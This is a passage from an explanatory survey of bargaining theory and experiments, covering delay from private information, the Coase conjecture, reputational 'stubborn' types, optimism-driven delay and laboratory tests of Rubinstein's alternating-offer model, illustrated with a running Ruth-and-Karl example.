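| 9.9 years | Karl offers 25 and Ruth accepts | 37% |

The price of 25 is halfway between their values, as it would have been with complete information. The players lost 63% of the gain while discovering terms they could have agreed on at the start if each had been able to prove their value. Larger gains produce earlier deals. If Karl had valued the boat at 80, he would have accepted Ruth's offer after three years.

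Cramton notes that this is only one of a continuum of equilibria. The equilibrium also depends on a rule that players cannot revise an offer while they wait for a reply. After asking for 40 and hearing nothing, Ruth would want to lower her price to reach a deal sooner. In his 1991 paper, Cramton treats this as a weakness of such models. He suggests that a seller might avoid lowering the price for fear of looking soft, but adds that reputation arguments can support many other equilibria too. Economists have since tested the model with data from eBay.

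### Why fast offers can remove the delay

Now suppose Ruth makes all the offers, one per round, and Karl can only accept or refuse. If she could commit to a single price forever, she would ask for 100. That price has a 60% chance of a sale, so it would earn her 60 on average, compared with 50 from a price Karl would always accept.

She has no way to keep this commitment. If Karl refused 100, she would conclude that he probably valued the boat at 50, and she would lower her price to 50 in the next round. A Karl who values it at 100 can foresee the reduction, so he will not pay 100 today. If he expects to gain 50 by waiting a round, he accepts a price p only if

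100 − p ≥ δ × 50.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the most Ruth can ask is 55. The buyer pays this at once if he values the boat at 100. Otherwise he buys it for 50 a round later. The table shows what happens as the rounds become shorter.

| Discount factor per round | Opening price | Price after a refusal | Ruth's average payoff | Average loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 55 | 10 |
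| 0.9 | 55 | 50 | 51 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 50.5 | 50 | 50.1 | 0.2 |

When Ruth can change her price every few minutes, she sells almost immediately, at a price close to the lowest that Karl might be willing to pay. Ronald Coase suggested in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would face this problem, a prediction known as the Coase conjecture. A 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes the seller as competing against her own "future selves". Ruth earns less because she can't commit to a price, but this also prevents waste. With a fixed price of 100, she would never sell the boat if Karl valued it at 50.

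In *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (1986), Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved the conjecture for a seller who names a price each period to buyers with a range of values. The result holds when buyers use stationary strategies, meaning that they decide whether to buy based only on the current price, not earlier ones. If every buyer values the good at more than it costs the seller, there is only one equilibrium, and buyers' strategies in it are stationary. The price then falls to the lowest buyer's value as the periods become shorter.

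If some buyers value the good at barely more than it costs, there are many equilibria, and stationarity becomes an extra assumption. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) showed in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* that without stationarity, the seller can earn anything from nothing to the full monopoly profit, even when offers follow each other very quickly. She can keep her price high if buyers would take a sudden cut as a sign of weakness and hold out for further cuts. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2002) conclude in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that substantial delay is possible in this case.

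The conjecture also assumes that only one side has private information. If Ruth's value is private too, she has a reason to hide it, because once Karl knows it he can expect her price to fall to that level. Ausubel and Deneckere (1992), in *Durable Goods Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, proved that if the lowest-cost seller opens with a price close to her cost, the chance of trade must approach zero. The expectation of a falling price, which leads to almost immediate agreement when one side is uninformed, can therefore prevent agreement when both are.

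Admati and Perry's result differs because Karl can choose to stay silent while Ruth's price is fixed. If she could lower it every minute, he would not have to wait for years to get a better offer. In Cramton's two-sided model, how fast the players can reply makes little difference. With a discount rate of 10% a year, changing the minimum time between offers from a day to a minute alters the payoffs by less than 0.1%. Whether private information causes long delays therefore depends on whether negotiators hold to their offers while they wait or revise them, and both seem plausible in some settings.

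### Pretending to be stubborn

A buyer who values the boat at 50 behaves like someone who refuses on principle to pay more than 50. Roger Myerson used this similarity in 1991 to recast the Coase conjecture as a result about reputation. Ruth gives in almost at once if offers are frequent, Karl might be stubborn, and she is known not to be. Even a small chance that Karl is stubborn is enough, because he can pretend to be.

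In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that each player may be stubborn, always demanding the same share and refusing anything less. A rational player can imitate a stubborn one. Making a different offer reveals that a player is rational, and the opponent can then hold out until that player concedes. When offers are frequent, a rational player's only sensible choices are therefore to keep insisting or give in. This is a war of attrition, as in the game with "low" and "high" demands.

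Suppose Ruth and Karl each demand 60% of a pie worth 100, and both have a discount rate of 10% a year. If Ruth gives in now, she gets 40. If she waits, she loses 4 a year in interest on that 40, but she gains 20 if Karl gives in first. She is willing to leave the date of her concession to chance only if these effects cancel out, so Karl must concede at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 a year. The same calculation for Karl gives the same rate for Ruth.

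In general, if player i demands the share α_i and player j the share α_j, player j can get 1 − α_i by conceding and gains α_i + α_j − 1 if i concedes. Waiting for a short time dt costs j an amount r_j(1 − α_i)dt. If λ_i is the rate at which i concedes, waiting also brings j an expected gain of λ_i(α_i + α_j − 1)dt. The two are equal when

λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i)/(α_i + α_j − 1).

Each player's rate of concession depends on the other's impatience. If Karl becomes more impatient, Ruth has to concede faster to keep him willing to wait.

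Leaving aside the players who really are stubborn, Ruth and Karl each concede at a rate of 0.2 a year, for a combined rate of 0.4. They wait 2.5 years on average and lose a fifth of the pie. Each expects 40, the same as from conceding at the start. The table shows what happens when both demand more or less than 60%.

| Share each demands | Each player's concession rate per year | Average wait | Share of the pie lost |
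|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 1.1 years | 10% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 2.5 years | 20% |
| 70% | 0.075 | 6.7 years | 40% |
| 80% | 0.033 | 15 years | 60% |

The chance that a player is truly stubborn determines how long rational players can hold out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Karl is stubborn and will never give in. Rational players gradually give in, so the longer he holds out, the more likely he is to be stubborn. The probability is 27% after five years and reaches 100% after 11.5 years. The same is true of Ruth if she also has a 10% chance of being stubborn. There is then a 1% chance that both players are stubborn and never agree.

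Abreu and Gul show that both probabilities must reach 100% at the same moment. If Ruth became certain that Karl was stubborn while he was still unsure about her, a rational Ruth would give in immediately. Karl would therefore stop conceding shortly before that moment, because it would be worth waiting for her to give in. That would upset the balance that makes both willing to wait.

This condition leaves only one equilibrium, in which a small difference in reputation can matter a lot. Suppose the chance that Ruth is stubborn is 1%, while Karl's is still 10%. Her reputation would take 23 years to reach certainty, twice as long as his. To catch up, she must give in at the start with 90% probability. If she doesn't give in then, Karl raises his estimate from 1% to 10%, and the war of attrition continues as before. Karl can expect 58 and Ruth only 40.

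### When stubborn people are very rare

If stubborn players always demand 60% of the pie, and Ruth and Karl are equally likely to be stubborn, the two lose at least a fifth of the pie on average, however rare stubborn players are. This result changes when there are many kinds of stubborn player and rational players can choose which kind to imitate.

Suppose Ruth still demands 60% but Karl asks for 55%, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being truly stubborn. Ruth then concedes at a rate of 0.27 and Karl at a rate of 0.30. Karl's reputation for stubbornness grows faster because his concession rate is higher, so Ruth must make up the difference by giving in at the start with a probability of 78%. If the chance of stubbornness were one in a trillion, she would give in at the start with a probability of 95%. As stubbornness becomes rarer, the greedier player almost always gives in at the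 start, so both have a reason to moderate their demands.

Abreu and Gul prove that, with a rich enough set of stubborn types, delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. Ruth's share then tends to r2/(r1 + r2), as in Rubinstein's game with frequent offers, where r1 is her discount rate and r2 is Karl's. Long delays in this model therefore require either a real chance of meeting a stubborn opponent or a limited choice of demands to imitate.

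The two theories still differ in how much the bargaining rules matter. In Rubinstein's game, if Ruth takes twice as long as Karl to make a counteroffer, her share falls from a half to a third, even if both times are very short. In Abreu and Gul's game, once the players have announced their demands, such details do not matter as long as both can make frequent offers. Abreu and Gul object that Rubinstein's outcome depends on a marginal feature, the players' slight impatience between offers, but admit that others could say the same about the slight irrationality in their own model. They also warn that details may matter again if stubborn players are willing to accept somewhat less than they demand. Abreu and Gul's model has at least some laboratory support. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) found that subjects imitated stubborn types.

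The option of going to court or arbitration can change how fast a reputation grows. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, point out that more than 95% of salary arbitration cases in the National Hockey League settle before the hearing. In their model, players with a justified claim go to court as soon as they have collected their evidence, and players without one may bluff.

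The option of going to court can hurt a player. If Ruth could have gone to court by now but hasn't, Karl becomes less convinced that she has a case. Suppose both have a discount rate of 10% a year, justified claims are very rare, and Ruth would need two years on average to collect the evidence for one. The rate at which evidence arrives, 0.5 a year, then replaces her discount rate in Abreu and Gul's formula, and her share falls from a half to a sixth. If both players can get to court quickly, there may also be equilibria in which they negotiate forever.

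### When both expect to win

Ruth and Karl may also fail to settle even if neither is hiding anything. Suppose she is suing him for 100, and a trial would cost each of them 10. She thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, but he thinks she has a 40% chance. She expects to gain 60 by going to court, so she won't settle for less, while he expects to lose 50 and won't pay more. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) reviews a long line of models in which cases go to trial for this reason. Risk-neutral parties can't settle when the plaintiff's estimate of her chances exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs as a share of the claim. Here the estimates differ by 30 percentage points, and the combined costs are 20% of the claim.

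The same problem can arise when there is no judge. Suppose Ruth and Karl have the fruit that falls in value from 100 to 60 after a week and is worthless after that. They haven't been told who will make the last offer, but each is certain of making it and so expects to get all 60 by waiting. They would need 120 between them to agree today, but the fruit is worth only 100, so they wait, although both know that they will lose 40 of the value. More generally, if the fruit is worth 1 today and δ after a week, each expects to get δ by waiting, and no deal is possible today if 2δ is greater than 1.

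Yildiz (2003) showed in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that this argument depends on there being only a short time to bargain, so it may explain fewer delays than people's frequent overoptimism would suggest. Suppose the fruit lasts for four rounds and still loses 40% of its value each round, and each player is always certain of making every remaining offer. The table works backward from the last round.

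| Round | Value of the fruit | What each expects by refusing | Total they need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.6 | 0 | 0 | Agreement; the proposer takes 21.6 |
| 3 | 36 | 21.6 | 43.2 | No agreement |
| 2 | 60 | 21.6 | 43.2 | Agreement; the proposer keeps 38.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 38.4 | 76.8 | Agreement; the proposer keeps 61.6 |

In round 2 they know that a refusal would lead to a long and costly wait, so either would accept an offer of 21.6. That leaves the proposer with only 38.4. In round 1 each is sure of being the proposer in round 2, but 38.4 is not worth waiting for. Making an offer is now worth less to them, although they are as optimistic as before about getting to make it.

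To see why this holds more generally, let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that Ruth and Karl each assign to making the offer in a given round. Yildiz measures their optimism by y = p1 + p2 − 1, which is 0 if they agree about the odds and 1 if each is certain. Let S be the sum of what they expect at the start of a round, as a fraction of the pie in that round, and let S′ be the same sum for the following round. They can agree if δS′ is no more than 1. The proposer then keeps the saving from not waiting, 1 − δS′, in addition to their own continuation value. Since each player expects to receive this saving with their own probability,

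S = 1 + y(1 − δS′).

If S′ is at least 1, the saving is at most 1 − δ, so S cannot exceed 2 − δ. That bound is never more than 1/δ, so the players can also agree one round earlier. The same argument applies to every earlier round.

If the discount factor is 0.9 and each player is always certain of making all the remaining offers, the players in a seven-round game don't agree until the last round, by which time 47% of the pie is lost. In an eight-round game, they agree at once. A nearby deadline can therefore cause a delay that a more distant one would prevent. This delay is certain, and the players know from the start how long it will last, whereas when private information causes delay, some types usually settle at once.

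Yildiz's theorem covers only beliefs about future bargaining power that both players know and that do not change much, so he does not conclude that optimism is harmless. If Karl's optimism were private, he would have a reason to exaggerate it, and Yildiz expects this would cause delays like those in Abreu and Gul's model. Optimism about what a player could get outside the negotiation may also cause delay.

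Bargainers may also wait because they expect beliefs to change. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz considers optimists who expect to learn about their bargaining power as they negotiate. If Ruth is sure that her position is strong, she also expects the evidence to convince Karl, so she waits for him to see it. He waits for the same reason. They settle once they are learning too slowly to justify waiting longer. According to Yildiz's review, they may lose about 17% of the pie by waiting.

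### More players or a changing pie

The immediate agreement theorem is for two players, whose optimism can never exceed 1. If three players must all agree and each is certain of making every offer, their optimism y is 2, because the three probabilities add up to 3. S may then swing between high and low values instead of settling down. *Waiting to Settle* (Ali 2006) gives an example with five rounds and a discount factor of 0.57. The amounts below are percentages of the pie in each round.

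| Round | What each player expects by refusing | Total for three players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Agreement; the proposer takes 100 |
| 4 | 57 | 171 | No agreement |
| 3 | 32.5 | 97.5 | Agreement; the proposer keeps 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | Agreement; the proposer keeps 60 |
| 1 | 34 | 103 | No agreement |

The proposer in round 3 has to give up so much that being the proposer is worth little. The other players will therefore accept little in round 2, so the proposer there keeps 60, and all three players want to wait for that opportunity. They agree in round 2, after losing 43% of the pie. Ali shows that when optimism is this extreme, delay can occur in games of any length. More moderate optimism leads to immediate agreement in every game that is long enough.

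Ortner's *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (2012) returns to two players but lets the size of the pie change. Suppose the pie is 50 today and has an even chance in each round of growing to 100, where it then stays. With a discount factor of 0.6, waiting for the larger pie is worth 42.9 in total, so Ruth and Karl should divide the 50 now. But if each is certain of making the next offer, each expects 26.8 from waiting. Together they would need 53.6 to agree now, and the pie is only 50, so they wait. In Merlo and Wilson's model, where the players have the same beliefs and discount factor, they would have agreed.

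Both kinds of delay become negligible when offers are frequent, because the right to make the next offer is then worth very little and disagreement about who will have it hardly affects what the players expect. In Ali's three-player game, delay can destroy at most about 2% of the pie when the discount factor is 0.99. Persistent optimism is therefore a weak explanation for long delays between negotiators who can reply within a day, unless they also face a deadline or expect to persuade each other.

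### Losing track of the deadline

In all these games with a last round, the players know when they have reached it. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) assumes that the responder cannot tell one round from another. This assumption can apply even when the responder forgets nothing. For example, a union's bargaining committee may know the date but have a mandate that lists the proposals it can accept, with no provision for changing the list as time runs out.

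Suppose Ruth makes both offers in a two-round game, and each time she can propose either 60 for herself and 40 for Karl, or 40 for herself and 60 for him. If Karl knew which round it was, he would accept 40 in the last round, and therefore also in the first. If he doesn't know, he may refuse 40 even in the last round, hoping that Ruth will offer 60 later.

With a discount factor of 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which Karl accepts 40 two thirds of the time. Ruth always offers 40 in the first round. In the last round, she gets 40 for certain if she offers him 60. If she offers him 40 again, she gets 60 two thirds of the time, which is also 40 on average. She is therefore willing to choose at random, and she offers him 60 two thirds of the time, just often enough to make him indifferent between accepting and rejecting 40. They fail to agree in the first round a third of the time, and in about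 4% of cases they never agree. The game also has equilibria with immediate agreement, so losing track of the date makes delay possible but not inevitable.

This delay depends on Ruth having only two plans. If she can divide the money freely and plans to offer Karl an amount x in the next round, she can offer slightly more than δx now. He would accept, because x a round later is worth only δx to him, and she would keep more. The same reasoning applies to any positive offer she might plan, so she ends up offering nothing and he accepts immediately. Wittbrodt finds that with divisible money, an equilibrium with delay exists only if δ equals 1. In that case, waiting destroys no value, and the players can lose only if they reach the deadline without a deal.

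## Laboratory bargaining over shrinking sums of money

Most of the models so far assume that Ruth and Karl can work out what they would get by waiting. Economists began to test this assumption in the laboratory soon after Rubinstein published his model, and the early experiments led to opposite conclusions.

### How the experiments work

In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak describe the usual design, in which pairs of subjects play the alternating-offer game for money. Subjects usually play several games with different partners.

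The experimenter pays everyone at the end of the session, however many rounds they took, so a discount factor of 0.6 means only that each rejection destroys 40% of the remaining sum. Subjects therefore don't have to guess how patient their partners are, but the results show how people respond to a shrinking pie, not to their own impatience. To give the players different discount factors, the experimenter can have them divide chips. After a rejection, a chip might keep 60% of its value for Ruth but only 40% for Karl.

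No session can last forever, so experimenters can only approximate a game without a last round. Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, told subjects they could take their time but the computer would interrupt them if they took unexpectedly long. The computer stopped any game that ran past ten minutes or past round 28 or 29.

### Two rounds, then five

In *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory* (1985), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had pairs of subjects divide 100 pence, which shrank to 25 pence if the responder refused the first offer. There were only two rounds, so the theory predicts an opening offer of 25 pence. The most common offer in the first game was an equal split. Subjects who had been responders then became proposers in a second game, and their most common offer was close to 25 pence. People seemed to use their bargaining power once they had played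 as responders. However, the instructions told subjects they would be doing the experimenters a favor by maximizing their winnings, which may have discouraged equal offers.

In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining* (1986; published in a journal in 1988), Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel got the same result with two rounds but not with more. They chose the sums so that the predicted opening offer was $1.25 in every game.

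| Rounds | Sum available in each round | Predicted offer | Most common offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.00, $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $5.00, $2.50, $1.25 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $5.00, $1.70, $0.58, $0.20, $0.07 | $1.25 | $1.70 |

In each game, most proposers offered the whole value of the second-round pie. In theory, this is the right offer with two rounds but too generous with five. In the five-round game, a responder who refused would have to leave the other player 45 cents of the $1.70 second-round pie, and so could keep only $1.25.

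Neither the theory nor an equal-split rule fits all three games. Neelin and colleagues concluded that calling the subjects in the two-round game "gamesmen" had been premature. The subjects may have looked only one round ahead.

### Refusing money and then asking for less

In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989), Ochs and Roth varied the discount factors and the number of rounds. The table shows the opening offer the theory predicts for each of their eight games, as a share of the first pie.

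| First proposer's discount factor | Responder's discount factor | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 36% |

These predictions were of little use. First proposers had an advantage regardless of what the theory predicted, although in two of the games it gives the responder 60%. (Heggedal and McKay, in *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments* (2024), have since revisited the study.)

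The refusals were even harder to reconcile with the theory. Suppose Ruth offers Karl 35 of 100, and the pie will shrink to 40 if he refuses. He refuses and proposes that they take 20 each. Economists call this a disadvantageous counteroffer because he asks for less than he turned down. Ochs and Roth found many such counteroffers in their own data and a similar pattern in the earlier experiments.

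| Experiment | First offers | Share rejected | Share of rejections followed by a disadvantageous counteroffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binmore, Shaked and Sutton | 81 | 15% | 75% |
| Neelin and colleagues | 165 | 14% | 65% |
| Ochs and Roth | 760 | 16% | 81% |

A player who understood the rules and cared only about money would never do this. Ochs and Roth concluded that the subjects' payoffs in money did not measure what they wanted. This weakens the experiments as tests of the theory, because its predictions depend on how much each player values each outcome. If Karl would rather have 20 in an equal split than 35 when Ruth gets 65, his continuation value is higher than the experimenter thinks. Ochs and Roth suggest that such uncontrolled preferences may also be why the earlier experiments led to conflicting conclusions.

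Refusals like Karl's also give selfish proposers a reason to be generous. In the three-round game with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4, Ruth should offer 16% according to the theory. If she expects Karl to refuse anything below 40%, she does better to offer 40%, even if she doesn't care about him. Kahn and Murnighan ran a related experiment in 1993. Zwick and Mak report that both this pair and Ochs and Roth thought that people dislike unfair treatment and that proposers look for the least the other side will accept, but that neither pair concluded that bargainers try to be fair.

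### Games with no announced last round

In 1990, Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal tested whether subjects do better at Rubinstein's own game, which has no end to work backward from, using a pie of 60 Israeli shekels. According to Zwick and Mak, the predictions were wrong even about which player would do better. In the agreements reached, first proposers got the smallest average share when they had the higher discount factor and the largest when they had the lower one, the reverse of the predicted order.

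One possible reason is that subjects were trying to equalize the money they took home. If Ruth's chips have lost half their value after a rejection and Karl's have lost only a tenth, she needs more chips than he does to end up with the same amount of money. The table shows the shares that would equalize their earnings in the second round of the first experiment.

| First proposer's discount factor | Other player's discount factor | Predicted share for first proposer | Share that equalizes earnings in round 2 |
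|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 91% | 36% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 18% | 64% |

A model based on equal earnings fitted the results well. The subjects' behavior didn't get closer to the theory's predictions with experience, and they made many counteroffers that would have given them less money than the offers they had just rejected. The results of a second experiment, with discount factors as low as 0.17, also reversed the order the theory predicted. Rejecting an offer was extremely expensive in that experiment, so the theory's failure can't be due to costs too small to notice.

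*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson, 2007) looked more closely at learning. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes the design. A coin toss chose the proposer in each round. Player 1 had to give up two units of money for player 2 to gain one, so they could, for example, take 4 each, or 8 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. The theory predicts the 8 and 2 split when the discount factors are 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, and 4 each when the factors are swapped.

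Subjects first played eight practice games against a computer that steered them toward either an equal outcome of 4 each or an unequal outcome of 8 and 2. They then played 16 games against each other. When the theory predicted 4 each, subjects who had practiced the unequal outcome moved steadily toward the equal one. When the theory predicted 8 and 2, subjects who had practiced the equal outcome hardly moved toward the unequal one, and those who had practiced the unequal outcome stayed at around 7 and 2.5.

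The theory's one clear success was predicting a move toward equality, which a fairness norm would also predict. But the subjects also responded to the rules. Their opening proposals reflected the proposer's advantage, and their behavior changed with practice and with their role. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson could explain much of the data by assuming that subjects respond to recent agreements and are somewhat inclined to refuse unequal offers.

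Zwick and Mak describe two views of fairness in these experiments. Werner Güth and his colleagues, who had studied take-it-or-leave-it offers in 1982, held that subgame perfection does not predict behavior when the payoffs it implies are socially unacceptable. Binmore and his colleagues thought that people start with a familiar rule, such as equal division, and abandon it if experience shows that another rule pays better.

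Binmore and Swierzbinski add that learning may be too slow to observe. Since any division can be a Nash equilibrium in a take-it-or-leave-it game too, a group that begins with a customary split may have little reason to leave it. They describe a computer simulation in which proposers start by offering about $33 of $40, and the population stays near that split for some 5,000 rounds before moving to an offer of $10. Laboratory subjects usually play about ten rounds. The argument explains why fair offers can persist among people who care almost entirely about money, but it also makes it hard to test the claim that they would eventually learn to play otherwise.

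### When refusing makes the gap wider

In some bargaining games people accept very unequal divisions, which suggests that a simple dislike of inequality does not explain why they resist them in others. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1990 with a pie of 30 shekels and a fixed cost for each round. In one version the cost was 0.1 shekels for one player and 2.5 for the other. Rubinstein's theory predicts that the player with the lower cost will get everything, or nearly everything, and this time experienced subjects generally behaved as predicted. Players with low costs made extreme demands, and players with high costs often accepted them or offered such terms themselves.

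Zwick and Mak explain the contrast by how refusing an offer affects the gap between the players' earnings. When the pie shrinks by a fraction, a weak player who keeps refusing eventually brings both players' earnings close to zero, so the gap almost disappears. With fixed costs of 0.1 and 2.5 shekels, each refusal puts the weak player another 2.4 shekels behind. A person who dislikes inequality therefore has a reason to hold out in the first game but not in the second.

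An experiment by Weg and Zwick in 1994 supports this explanation. Pairs of subjects divided $20, and each round cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. In some games they could quit, which left both players with only the costs they had already run up. The theory predicts the same division with or without this option, because a threat to quit would not be credible.

When the low-cost player moved first and subjects had some experience, that player got at least 80% of the pie in 59% of the games without the option to quit and in none of the games with it. High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games, but the possibility was enough to moderate the demands, an effect that an observer who saw only the agreements would have missed.

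In 1999 Zwick and Chen tested whether the cost of rejecting an offer also affects how players respond. Their subjects divided HK$50, and each rejection cost one player between $0.50 and $5 and the other between $10 and $14.50. High-cost players made more disadvantageous counteroffers when rejection cost the other player more, and fewer when it cost them more. This pattern suggests that many disadvantageous counteroffers are deliberate, because confusion would not produce it. Some subjects in the earlier experiments may still have rejected an offer without noticing how much the pie would shrink.

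Such counteroffers became less common with experience, even though the low-cost players' opening demands did not fall. The high-cost players had learned to accept less. A shrinking pie can discourage people from resisting unequal terms if refusing hurts them much more than it hurts the other side.

### How far ahead people look

Dislike of unfair treatment can't explain why some subjects offered the whole second-round pie in a five-round game. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) studied subjects' reasoning by recording what they looked at. Their game had three rounds with the same sums as Neelin's, $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25, and subjects had to call up each sum on a computer screen. Someone working backward would need to look at the last sum first, then the earlier ones. Subjects instead looked only a short way ahead. They offered $2.11 on average,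 much closer to an even split than to the predicted $1.25.

Subjects also played against robots, which cannot feel cheated or spend their winnings. Someone who makes generous offers only out of concern for others, or in return for kindness, should therefore offer a robot $1.25. The subjects offered robots only a little less than they offered people, so concern for the other player explains little of the gap between $1.25 and $2.11. Limited reasoning must explain much of the rest.

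Johnson and colleagues then taught some subjects to work backward, which they learned quickly. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. This shows that reasoning affects the terms, but a player who knows the solution still has to deal with people who don't. Ruth may understand that Karl should accept $1.25 but still offer him more because she doubts that he will.

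Limited reasoning explains the offers better than the refusals. In a two-round game, a responder who turns down 35 when only 40 will be left, and then asks for 20 of it, has no rounds after that to misunderstand. Both explanations seem necessary, and they reinforce each other, because proposers who can't work out the solution have more reason to choose an offer that few people would refuse.

### Stubborn opponents and public commitments

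Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer noted that disadvantageous counteroffers could also come from stubborn players, who always insist on the same share of whatever remains. In their experiment, subjects made simultaneous demands and, if these were incompatible, repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. Some subjects imitated stubborn players, and some made first demands low enough to give a stubborn opponent what they would want. A reputation for stubbornness can therefore lead to early agreement as well as delay.

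Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested whether subjects would imitate stubborn bargainers in a game of alternating offers. The pie shrank by 10% a round, so Rubinstein's solution gives the first proposer 53%. In some games, subjects knew that they might meet a robot that always demanded 70%. As the theory of stubborn types predicts, subjects imitated the robots, and this delayed agreement.

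In other games, either player could end the talks and give each of them a third of the pie. A third is more than the 30% a robot would leave, so a rational player would never give in to a robot, which makes imitating one pointless. In games with robots, this option sharply reduced both imitation and delay. In games without them, it reduced delay but not imitation, perhaps because subjects had no shared idea of what a stubborn player would demand.

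The option to end the talks reduced delay but brought no overall gain in efficiency, because ending them destroys a third of the pie and subjects did so more often than the theory predicts. Some left when they could have earned more by accepting an unequal offer. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of being worse off than the other player, since someone who was merely stubborn about getting half would not leave with a third of the pie.

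Commitments can work differently if people make them openly and choose moderate terms. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of subjects divide €12 in a single round. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing, so disagreement destroyed €10. In one version, the responder could first make a binding and visible commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A responder who cared only about money would demand €10, leaving the proposer with the same €2 as without a deal.

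Most responders committed to about half the money. When both players could commit simultaneously, responders' commitments were even closer to half. Proposers also committed to half, although in theory they could only lose by restricting themselves. In the later games, pairs in both versions obtained almost all the available money, while players in the ordinary take-it-or-leave-it game continued to lose money through refused offers.

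Binding commitments make endless disagreement possible in the repeated demand game, but in this experiment they seem to have helped people avoid disagreement. A proposer who could see the responder's minimum no longer had to guess which offers would be refused. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the moderate demands. The sum did not shrink over several rounds, so the experiment can't show whether commitments would help as much when the parties have time to test each other.

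### Prompt agreement and near-equal shares

Responders accepted roughly 85% of first offers in the three early experiments. This fits the prediction of immediate agreement fairly well, but they might have accepted just as many if the pie had not shrunk. Someone offered almost half has little reason to refuse, whether delay shrinks the pie by 40% or not at all.

A more demanding test needs discount factors that make the predicted division very unequal. Vollstädt ran one with 244 men, who each played four games. In the balanced version, the first proposer had a discount factor of 0.60 and the responder 0.70, which gives a predicted split of 52 to 48. In the unbalanced version, the proposer's factor was 0.95 and the predicted split was 90 to 10. The theory predicts agreement in the first round in both versions.

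| | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share for the first proposer | 52% | 90% |
| Average opening demand | 52.6% | 57.7% |
| Agreement in the first round | About 85% | About 73% |
| Average final round | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The predicted share rose by 38 percentage points, but the average demand rose by only 5, and refusals also increased. In a third version, Vollstädt asked subjects to imagine themselves in the other player's position before each decision, but this did not speed up agreement.

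Unequal power may not be the only reason for the longer negotiations. In the unbalanced version, the first proposer lost only 5% of the pie's value after a rejection, compared with 40% in the balanced version, so that player also had less to lose by holding out. The responder lost 30% in both. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of unequal power from the effect of reducing one side's loss from delay.

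The games that Neelin and colleagues designed offer better evidence that people respond to the shrinking pie. The usual offer was $2.50 when the first refusal would destroy half the pie, $1.70 when it would destroy about two thirds, and $1.25 when it would destroy three quarters. Subjects who were simply splitting the money equally would have offered $2.50 every time. The theory predicted the same offers in all three games, so it was wrong about the size of the offer in two of them. But proposers kept more when refusal was more costly, which is the basic effect in Ruth and Karl's two-round game.

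## Experiments that change what delay costs

In the usual laboratory design, bargainers who reject an offer lose money but don't have to wait. Real negotiators do have to wait, their talks may collapse in the meantime, and they sometimes gain from the delay. Several experimenters have therefore changed the other consequences of delay as well as the amount of money lost.

### Three ways to make a rejection costly

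Heggedal and McKay compared three methods of discounting in *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments*. They first repeated three of Ochs and Roth's games, in which the pie shrinks after each rejection. They then kept the pie at its full size, but each rejection delayed payment by a week or a month. In the third version, players had to wait a week before the next offer.

For the first two methods, 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen each played ten games, always in the same role but with changing partners. One randomly chosen game counted for payment, with a pie worth about €80 in Oslo and €40 in Copenhagen. For the third, 100 people recruited online played five games at the same time, bargaining over $5 in each.

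When payment is postponed, the experimenter controls only the length of the wait, and the discount factor depends on how patient the subjects are. Heggedal and McKay estimated the discount factor by having subjects choose between money now and larger sums later. In the laboratory, subjects on average valued money a week away at 87% of money today, and money a month away at 83.6%. The table shows the offers the theory predicts from these figures and what subjects did.

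| What a rejection does | Rounds | Proposer's factor or delay | Responder's factor or delay | Predicted opening offer | Average opening offer | First offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the pie | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16% | 43.4% | 13% |
| Shrinks the pie | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 42.3% | 12% |
| Shrinks the pie | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 45.4% | 23% |
| Postpones payment | 3 | One week | One month | 10.9% | 44.5% | 36% |
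| Postpones payment | 2 | One week | One month | 83.6% | 46.4% | 28% |
| Postpones payment | 2 | One week | One week | 87.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
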